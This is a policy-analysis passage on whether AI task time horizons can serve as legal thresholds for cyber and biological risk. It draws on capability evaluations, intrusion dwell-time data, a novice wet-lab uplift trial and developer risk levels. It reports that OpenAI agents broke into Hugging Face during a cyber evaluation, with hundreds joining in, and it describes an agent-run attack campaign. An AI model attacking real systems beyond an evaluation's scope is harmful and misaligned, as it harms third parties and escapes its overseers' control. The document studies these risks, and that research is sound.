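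Much of this gap may come from the human times. Peters relied mainly on Cybench's first solve times when estimating how long other challenges take. In a reply to a reader, Peters agreed that this could be a major reason the horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software. In a follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters adds that each model had only one attempt at a task, that AI had helped to estimate the human times, and that all the longer tasks came from contests.

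A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. On its own software tasks, METR found a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 would therefore meet a trigger set at one workday on METR's tasks but not on Lyptus's. A regulator could correct for the difference if the same fourfold ratio held for other models, but one model isn't enough to show that.

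The three-hour figure also depends on a limit of two million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web summary of the study, Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex retry its failed tasks with ten million tokens, and the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the recent pace of progress, that increase would take about ten months. Some of the increase may come from the second attempt rather than the higher limit, since Lyptus reran only the failures. But a real attacker can also try again and use more tokens, so the higher figure is probably closer to what a regulator needs.

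| Source | Human times | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | mostly estimates, anchored to first solve times | 6 min (50%) | about 5 months |
| Petrov and Volkov, May 2025 | contest participants, from opening a challenge to submitting the flag | about 1 h (50%) | not given |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | study with ten professionals | about 3 h (50%) | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
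| AISI, February 2026 | experts timed on over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | 16 min for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (80%) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The estimates for the period since 2024 agree fairly well on the pace of progress but differ greatly on how long the horizons are. Like METR's figures, they are therefore more useful for forecasting when a hazard might arrive than for deciding whether a model has reached a legal threshold.

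### AISI's trend and the end of its scale

AISI estimates the doubling time using a suite of narrow tasks that test skills such as reverse engineering in a self-contained setting. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimate fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether these two models are a one-off jump or part of a new, faster trend.

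The revision of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 makes a big difference to a regulator. Going from a workday horizon to a work-month takes 4.3 doublings, which is almost three years at the November estimate and 20 months at the February one. The faster estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out still gives between 4.1 and 5 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results. But METR tests many of the same models on related skills, so the agreement is weaker support than a fully independent measurement would be.

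The newest models broke far from the trend. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that would have grown to roughly 50 minutes by May 2026. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, so the trend line could have been somewhat higher. But by May, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 was doing the same on five of them.

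AISI's suite can no longer measure such models properly, because its longest task takes 12 hours and AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. The suite may show that a model's horizon exceeds a workday, but it can't distinguish a horizon of a work-week from one of a work-month.

AISI can calculate horizons for these models only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models fail too rarely for AISI to fit the curve. A fixed limit is sensible for comparing models over time, but it is a serious flaw in a legal trigger because it understates what a model could do for an attacker who uses more tokens.

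### A 20-hour attack on a simulated network

A real attack usually requires many steps across several machines, which a single hacking challenge doesn't test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a harder test called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that ends in full control of a simulated company network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

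In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

On the success curve from earlier (k = 0.845), a 30% success rate on a 20-hour task implies a 50% horizon of about 7 hours, and a 60% rate implies 32 hours. An update to the same model would move its horizon from less than a workday to most of a work-week.

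Ten attempts are too few to be sure of a change that large. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. But the newer version probably is better, because it also completed 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a second simulation involving industrial equipment, which the earlier version never finished. A rule that requires only one test before release would miss such improvements.

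Even a thousand attempts at "The Last Ones" would not give a dependable time horizon, because it is one task and Fithian found that repeated runs at one task tend to all succeed or all fail. For a similar reason, AISI doesn't use its two network simulations to estimate horizons.

The results suggest that a multi-step attack is harder than its length implies. On the same curve, a model that succeeds at 60% of 20-hour tasks should succeed at about 73% of 10-hour ones. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on AISI's 8- to 12-hour tasks, yet failed 4 in 10 attempts at the network even with 40 times as many tokens. A regulator who used only narrow challenges could therefore expect a model to be capable of a complete attack sooner than it will be.

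The simulation is also much easier than attacking a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Defenders affect the required horizon because they determine how often an attacker can fail and still succeed. The following figures assume the work takes 20 hours in every case.

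| Situation | Success rate needed | Required 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Many poorly defended targets, failures cost little | 10% | 1.5 h |
| One target, an even chance is enough | 50% | 20 h |
| One alert target, a failed attempt ends the attack | 80% | 103 h |

The 1.5-hour figure is probably too low, because Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about three hours on Lyptus's tasks but never completed AISI's attack in ten attempts. The 103-hour figure may also be too low, since avoiding detection would add to the work. Even so, the same attack can fall in the lowest band or take well over a work-week, depending on who is defending the network. A regulator could set the threshold by expected harm instead, but would still need to know how well likely victims can defend themselves.

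Attackers can also wait for a free model with similar abilities. AISI found that one open-weight model matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short, narrow tasks but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the longer network simulations. It was about four months behind those models on the narrow tasks and seven months behind on the simulations. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. If the seven-month gap held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April result in about November 2026.

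### Why months in a network may contain only hours of work

Security companies often measure an intrusion by its dwell time, the number of days between the break-in and its detection. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and cases involving a hidden access tool called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days.

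These figures can't serve as required time horizons. Suppose an espionage group spends a month preparing and then stays in a company's network for 122 days.

| Phase | Calendar time | Skilled-human work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing before entry | 30 days | 60 h |
| Getting in and learning how the network is organised | days 1–3 | 10 h |
| Waiting, with a half-hour check each week | days 4–115 | 8 h |
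| Finding and copying the documents | days 116–122 | 12 h |

The group works 30 hours over the 122 days, and the longest phase takes 12. If short notes are enough to carry what the group knows from one phase to the next, an agent that did all the work inside the network would only have to complete a 12-hour task. A regulator who treated the 122 days as full-time work would estimate about 700 hours (17 work-weeks), which is 58 times as long.

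If the group needed the agent to succeed at that task 80% of the time, the agent would need a 50% horizon of 62 hours, which is still less than a tenth of 700 hours.

Dwell time can also make an attack look easier than it is, because it leaves out the 60 hours of preparation before entry. If an agent also had to do the preparation and couldn't divide it, the relevant task length would be 60 hours, even if the company caught the group on its first day.

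The hours in this example are made up, but Mandiant describes real intruders who also leave long gaps between bursts of work. Some groups break into many organisations and set up access for a partner to use later. Spies often hide in network equipment that security software can't monitor, where an access tool can sit for months without anyone working on it.

Dwell time also depends heavily on the victim. It usually ends when a defender notices something, so better monitoring shortens it without reducing the work an attack takes. In ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim about the intrusion 44% of the time, since they wanted to be paid. The longest dwell times are especially uncertain, because many companies keep logs for only 90 days and can't tell when an intruder first got in.

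Very short times are equally misleading. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups' average breakout time, the period between first access and moving to another system, was 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest case took 27 seconds. Mandiant found that when one criminal group gives another access to a victim, the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

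Little skilled work can be done in 22 seconds. Most of the work comes earlier, because the first group now often installs its partner's tools during the break-in. A regulator who treated 22 seconds as the length of the task would wrongly conclude that almost any agent could do it.

These times still matter for deciding what protections to require. If attackers can spread within half an hour, a company that reviews its alerts once a day will be too late, whatever the horizon of the model the attackers use. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary (Kutscher, 2026), describes criminals who seek immediate impact and spies who try to stay as long as possible. Companies need to respond faster to stop the criminals and keep records for longer to detect the spies, but neither pattern shows what horizon a model would need.

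To work out what time horizon an intrusion corresponds to, an investigator would have to estimate how many hours the intruders actively worked and which steps depended on earlier ones. Investigators can sometimes estimate this from logs, but they are least likely to manage it for the most skilled intruders, who often erase their logs.

### Threat-actor tiers built on dwell time

James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses dwell time to classify attackers. The taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, is meant mainly for developers who plan to release a model's weights. Developers using it list the attackers they are worried about before they test the model, and describe each one by six attributes, including technical sophistication, money and "time horizon".

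Here the term means the calendar time an attacker spends pursuing a goal, including preparation, not the length of task an AI agent can complete. The tiers nevertheless look very much like horizon bands.

| Tier | How long the attacker pursues the goal | Share of Mandiant's intrusions with a dwell time in this range |
|---|---|---|
| T1, impulsive | under 24 hours | 42%, together with T2 |
| T2, expedient | 1 day to 1 week | counted with T1 |
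| T3, deliberate | 1 week to 1 month | 20% |
| T4, sustained | 1 to 6 months | 27% |
| T5, enduring | over 6 months | about 12% |

The last column gives dwell time, which differs from the attacker effort that the tiers define. Zhang counts preparation as part of that effort, but Mandiant measures dwell time from entry to detection. Detection may come long before or long after the attacker reaches the goal. The espionage group above spends 152 days on its goal, but its dwell time is 122 days. Zhang acknowledges that dwell time is only a proxy.

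Mandiant's cases aren't a random sample of attacks either. They include only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated, and small victims may rarely hire such a company. The shares are therefore weak evidence of how common each kind of attacker is.

Matching T3, a week to a month, with a horizon band from a work-week to a work-month would be a mistake. One of Zhang's examples in tier T2 is a criminal group of five people, who could do at most 200 hours of work in a full-time week. That limit applies to the people but not to their much faster agents. Even an impulsive attacker with less than a day might use an agent for a 40-hour job, while a patient spy might need help for only an hour.

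The tiers are more useful for designing tests. A developer worried about the five criminals could give test participants a week and several sessions with the model, while one worried about a state agency would have to allow far longer. Zhang also separates time from skill and money. This helps with the first of the six steps for working out a required horizon, which is to specify who carries out the attack and what help they have. The other steps still require timings of the work itself.

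### Human direction and groups of agents

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which people had eight hours to work on hacking challenges with the best chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and more technical users found the harder challenges very difficult. With today's agents, people without any security expertise can solve all of them, because agents can do much of the work that the chatbots left to people. A regulator worried about beginners should therefore test whole agents, and do so without expert help, since a skilled attacker can give an agent much more help than a beginner can.

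RAND points out that capture-the-flag tests measure only attack, so they miss how much AI may help defenders. A model that makes attackers twice as fast but helps companies fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them could do less harm than one would expect from its test scores. This is a reason to include active defenders in the tests, which AISI plans to do.

Real attacks have already involved agents with little human direction. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. *Attack window compression* (2025), an unsigned blog post on the case, describes a human operator who stepped in only for a few critical decisions.

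An operator who spots and corrects mistakes can lower the horizon the agent needs by turning a 20-hour task into several shorter ones, with perhaps an hour of their own work. An operator who only approves the next step leaves the agent with the same long task. In the blog post's examples, the operator mostly just tells the agent to continue or stop, so the agent may have needed a fairly long horizon even with a human in charge.

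This case was not typical of 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, largely from AI companies' own analyses. But Mandiant attributes most breaches in 2025 to ordinary human and system failures, and did not consider it a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Its investigations ended in December, before Mythos Preview completed AISI's network attack, so they offer little reassurance about newer models.

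Agents can also help one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

A group of agents could complete an attack that none of its members could finish alone, because they can try different approaches at once, pass on whatever works, and replace an agent that has lost track. A horizon measured on single agents would not show this. Adding agents may not help when each step depends on the one before, since 700 agents may have to wait for the same answer. To measure how much difference a group makes, evaluators could give AISI's 20-hour attack to one agent and then to a group of copies, with the same total number of tokens.

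## Biological and other physical hazards: why software horizons say little

A cyberattack happens on computers, so an agent can do almost all of it. To make a biological weapon, somebody also has to obtain materials and equipment and work with them by hand. The main danger from today's models is therefore uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. For example, a model could help someone who would have failed alone to make a known pathogen or toxin.

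### Why a short horizon can be enough

Much of the help a beginner needs comes in short answers. Suppose someone who has never repaired an engine asks a model for advice whenever she gets stuck, and each question would take a mechanic five minutes to answer. On the success curve used earlier (k = 0.845), a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would answer 89% of the questions correctly, and a model with a 40-hour horizon over 99%. If she can recognise a bad answer and ask again, the first model gives her most of the benefit she would get from the second. With either model, she would still have to loosen rusted bolts and find missing parts herself.

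Biology has much harder physical limits than engine repair. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian news report based on *The Guardian*, cites specialists who say that making biological weapons takes more than information. It also requires advanced knowledge, specialised equipment and materials that are hard to get. METR's software tasks test none of this, so a horizon measured on them can understate or overstate the risk. A short-horizon model might supply the one answer a capable group lacks, while a model that can complete month-long programming tasks might add little for someone without a laboratory.

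Stronger cyberattack skills don't always come with stronger virology skills. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi interprets Anthropic's test results as putting Opus 5 marginally ahead of Mythos 5 on virology, although Opus 5 is worse at carrying out cyberattacks with many steps. The reason, thezvi suggests, is that virology looks like a series of separate steps that don't require a very large model. That is a guess, and Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, which could explain much of the difference.

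The known cases of attempted misuse also involve people asking for information. According to Digi24, Anthropic reported in September that researchers in five cases had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, though legitimate laboratories do similar work. Police in India investigated suspected plotters who had asked chatbots about the toxin ricin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent.

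### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on uplift in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave everyone four hours of training in using large language models. A randomly chosen half then had access to the internet alone. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

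Between June and August 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
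|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completion rate the researchers planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completion rate outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, participants who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing people's chances of finishing or more than doubling them.

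Other measures point to modest help. People with models grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of a positive effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the planned one.

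Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. That is fair if "large" means much more than a doubling.

The trial also shows that this kind of help has little to do with task length. Each participant could spend 156 hours in the laboratory, almost a work-month, but those with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 short requests over 39 sessions. The models only had to answer these requests, not carry out the whole project, and many of the answers would take an expert minutes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

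### What the trial can say about later models

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk from the best models. Newer models are better at biology, and people are learning to use them. A real attacker might also have more time or training than the participants. But the trial was easier than reality in other ways, because participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project.

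A reanalysis suggests that bad advice caused a large part of the failures. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined one of the core tasks, in which people made a plan on a computer and then carried it out by hand. Of the 77 participants with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but their notebooks showed that only 29 used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

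If all 60 had followed a workable plan and the same share had succeeded at the laboratory work, about 25 would have finished the task, roughly twice as many as did. The true number would probably be lower, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Better advice could therefore make a real difference on this task, but most people who received it would still fail at the laboratory work.

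Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. Current models therefore probably provide greater uplift, but these findings don't show how much greater, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

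The trial also cannot show whether uplift grows with a model's time horizon, because it compared people with and without AI rather than people using different models. GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, became available only near the end of the trial. A second trial using models with 40-hour horizons would add a data point, but those models also know more biology, so the longer horizon might not be the reason for any change in uplift.

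Trials are also slow. According to METR (2026), this one cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for over a year. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a trial every six months and describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

### Expert-level answers and laboratory plans

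Beginners gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, they also scored higher than experts working without AI.

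Correct answers rose fourfold in the screen-based study, while the estimated gain was 1.42 in the laboratory trial, which used models of about the same generation. The two figures measure different things, and only ten people did the written tasks in the screen-based study. Still, treating that gain in correct answers as an equal gain in successful experiments would be a serious mistake.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for practical help with laboratory problems, the leading model of early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A regulator who waited for an eight-hour time horizon before testing for this ability would have waited until models could do tasks at least 16 times as long as questions on which they already beat experts.

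Models do less well where the right answer depends on experience. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark of questions about real laboratory procedures, found them comparatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse at judging which approach an expert would consider best. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a common kind of genetic experiment, but doesn't measure whether their plans lead to better results in the laboratory.

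Researchers disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) separates manual techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. It argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI grew cells, far more than expected. But only about one in 15 beginners without AI completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, so individual skills may be easy to learn while a whole sequence remains hard.

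### How developers judge biological risk

Companies' thresholds for biological risk don't mention time horizons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Its tests could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The tests included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and questions about virology.

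In July 2025, OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did this as a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the agent could provide such help. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason.

A trigger at one workday would have missed both models, since even GPT-5, released later, fell far short of it. It would first have applied almost nine months after the release of Opus 4. That may not have been too late, because the laboratory trial, which included Opus 4 with its filters off, found that the models gave modest help at most. But a regulator who wanted precautions as soon as a company could no longer rule out the danger would have needed biology tests.

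Anthropic now uses two levels, which cover chemical as well as biological weapons:

| Level | What the model could do | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | treated as reached |
| CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | judged not reached |

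Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes improvements in coding and long professional tasks. In the biological tests, however, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic also treats the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

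These levels describe the hazard far better than a number of hours would, but they rely heavily on judgement. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that it holds its CB-2 finding "with some uncertainty". In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that the finding depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

The wording of a threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks more demanding, since a model could greatly help such a team without being able to replace such specialists.

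Anthropic's safeguards also depend on subject matter. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring risky work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Such a filter can stop a dangerous question that takes an expert five minutes and allow a harmless research project that takes weeks, whereas a filter based on task length would do the reverse.

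Some biological models have no time horizon because they generate biological sequences rather than carry out tasks. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genetic data to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Such models can also be fairly small, so a rule based on either time horizon or training compute could miss them.

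### When a long horizon could matter

The case for horizon bands becomes stronger if agents run the research instead of advising people. In an automated laboratory, machines carry out experiments from written instructions. An agent running one could design an experiment, read the results and design the next, with much less need for a person's manual skill. The agent's work would then be a long series of decisions, each depending on earlier ones, which is what a time horizon is meant to measure.

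SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that agents can increasingly handle tasks in both computer-based design and laboratory experiments. The agents could also operate AI protein-design tools, but applied them inconsistently. Hong and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold once models are connected to laboratory automation tools.

The required horizon would still depend on whether the work can be divided. Suppose a harmless research project takes 30 rounds of experiments. In each round, a skilled person spends three hours designing the experiment, machines run it for two days, and the person spends two hours interpreting the results. If a short note after each round is enough for a newcomer to continue, the longest task is five hours. If every decision depends on a detailed understanding of all the earlier rounds, the longest task is 150 hours, close to a work-month. The 60 days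 of machine time don't count towards either figure.

Long horizons probably matter more for novel weapons than for known ones, because developing a new weapon is a research project with failures that no manual describes, while a beginner copying a known one needs answers. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted by Digi24, expects AI to amplify the expertise of groups that already have it. Such groups may also have the equipment and staff that beginners lack, so physical limits would hold them back less.

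Even with automation, someone still has to own the laboratory or persuade its operator to accept the work, and suppliers can refuse to sell materials. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which are meant to deter bioterrorism. Such rules work the same way whether the buyer's model has a horizon of an hour or a month.

Researchers could test the link with harmless projects in an automated laboratory. They would time skilled people on projects of different lengths, then give the same projects to models of similar age but different software horizons. The link would hold if success fell steadily with project length and if a model's software horizon predicted its results better than its score on short biology questions. If the short questions predicted success just as well, a regulator could use them and ignore the horizon. The UK's new AI Biosecurity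 Lab, which, according to Hindustan Times, has £100 million in government funding, would be a good place for this test.

A larger trial with beginners would also help, preferably with one group using a long-horizon model and the other using a shorter-horizon model that scores equally well on biology questions. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% completion rate at the usual 5% significance level. The total of about 640 is more than four times the number of people in the 2025 trial. Tracking how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, would reveal smaller differences with fewer people. The evidence is too thin to set a numerical biological threshold until such results exist.

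### Other physical hazards

Chemical weapons raise much the same problem as biological ones. A short answer from a model may help, but materials and safe handling limit what a person can do with it, so tests of chemical knowledge and uplift are more informative than a software horizon. Materials are an even stronger limit for nuclear weapons because they are scarce and closely guarded.

Attacks that damage power stations or factories through their computers are different because the attacker's work is mostly digital. One example is AISI's "Cooling Tower" simulation, an attack on industrial equipment. A regulator can estimate the horizon it requires in the same way as for other cyberattacks. The physical harm depends on the plant's safety systems and requires no further work from the agent.

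If an AI system controls a robot or drone directly, success may depend more on vision and quick reactions than on long plans. Horizons for visual computer use are much shorter than for software, and a similar gap could exist for robots. A horizon band for robots would need human completion times and AI success rates on physical tasks.

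## Do horizons track scores on dangerous-capability tests?

A regulator could still use a horizon measured on software tasks as a proxy for hazards involving biology, robots or anything else if models with longer horizons also score higher on dangerous-capability tests than other models of the same age. Nobody appears to have published a direct check of this on a large group of models. Most studies compare general ability with either hazard scores or horizons, and they often mix models of very different ages.

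### Why a high correlation is easy to find

Newer models have more training compute, better data and better methods, so they score higher on almost everything. Scores on any two tests will therefore tend to rise together, even if the tests measure unrelated skills.

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks in different categories. A regulator who finds that horizons correlate at 0.7 with a hazard test has therefore learned very little, because two unrelated benchmarks would probably correlate as strongly.

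Tests of hazardous knowledge follow the same pattern. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into a general-ability score for 26 chat models. This score correlated with accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, at 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, but a score that combines 12 benchmarks has less noise than a single one, which raises the WMDP correlations.

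Training compute predicted the biology scores even more closely, at 0.91. A regulator in 2024 could have used compute instead of horizons to predict which models would score highest on hazardous biology.

These models are now old, and WMDP tests only knowledge. Ren and colleagues also found that resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, doesn't rise with general ability. The correlations were between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick.

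### Tests that remove the trend

A regulator has to tell apart models that are on sale in the same month, so the useful question is whether horizons still predict hazard scores after removing the effect of release date. A partial correlation does this:

r = (r_HS − r_HD × r_SD) / √((1 − r_HD²) × (1 − r_SD²))

Here r_HS is the correlation between horizons and hazard scores, r_HD the correlation between horizons and release dates, and r_SD the correlation between hazard scores and release dates.

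Suppose, using invented figures, that horizons correlate with release dates at 0.95 and hazard scores correlate with release dates at 0.90. If horizons and hazard scores correlate at 0.87, their partial correlation controlling for release date is only 0.11. If they correlate at 0.93, it is 0.55. The two raw correlations are close, but at 0.87 a rule covering every model released after a certain date would work about as well as a horizon band.

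Researchers would need many models to measure this. With 20 models, a partial correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.80. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other avoids the need for a partial correlation, but it leaves even fewer models, and their horizons may be too close together to rank. METR (2026) puts the usual error in a horizon estimate at about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat less when comparing models with each other. A weak correlation could therefore result from noisy horizon estimates even if the link exists.

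The most demanding test is to fit the relation on existing models, record a prediction for a new model, and then measure that model. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* sets up a test of this kind, although it predicts horizons from general ability, not hazard scores from horizons. It treats the logarithm of the horizon as a linear function of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Very few of METR's tasks at the time took more than 16 hours, so for the strongest models, only the 80% horizons were expected to be measurable.

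The index itself has changed over time. Anthropic accidentally anchored one version to the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later corrected it. For Claude Opus 4.8, it then used 11 evaluations instead of 25, which slightly changed every model's score. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the relation between index and horizon had to be recalculated as a result. A regulator who relied on such a relation would need a version of the index that the developer can't change.

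A close fit across many models can still give poor predictions for individual ones. Aigazine, a news site, reports that Epoch AI's index explained 92% of the variation in METR's horizons (R² = 0.92) and predicted 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2. METR's own estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Lee implies about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. Both predictions were less than 60% of those figures. The high R² probably comes mostly from the large gap between old and new models, which doesn't help determine whether a new model is above or below a trigger.

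### An example with four models

Four published pairs of figures show that it is hard to learn much from a trend. The last column divides the rise in Epoch AI's index by the number of times the horizon doubled. For example, from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the index rose 5.6 points and the horizon grew by a factor of 3.36, or 1.75 doublings, which gives 3.2 points per doubling.

| Model | Release | Epoch index | 50% horizon | Index points per doubling since the previous model |
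|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 min | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 min | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | 719 min | 3.2 |

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. The figures in the table fall, which suggests that horizons have begun to grow faster than general ability.

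However, small changes to the data can remove or exaggerate this pattern. The first three horizons come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% to correct a modelling mistake. The Opus 4.6 figure dates from after this correction. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20% and left o3's unchanged, the last two figures in the table would be 5.8 and 2.7 instead of 3.5 and 3.2.

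A single task could matter just as much. Lee quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing one task might have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The last figure in the column would then be 4.8 or 2.3, making it either the highest or the lowest.

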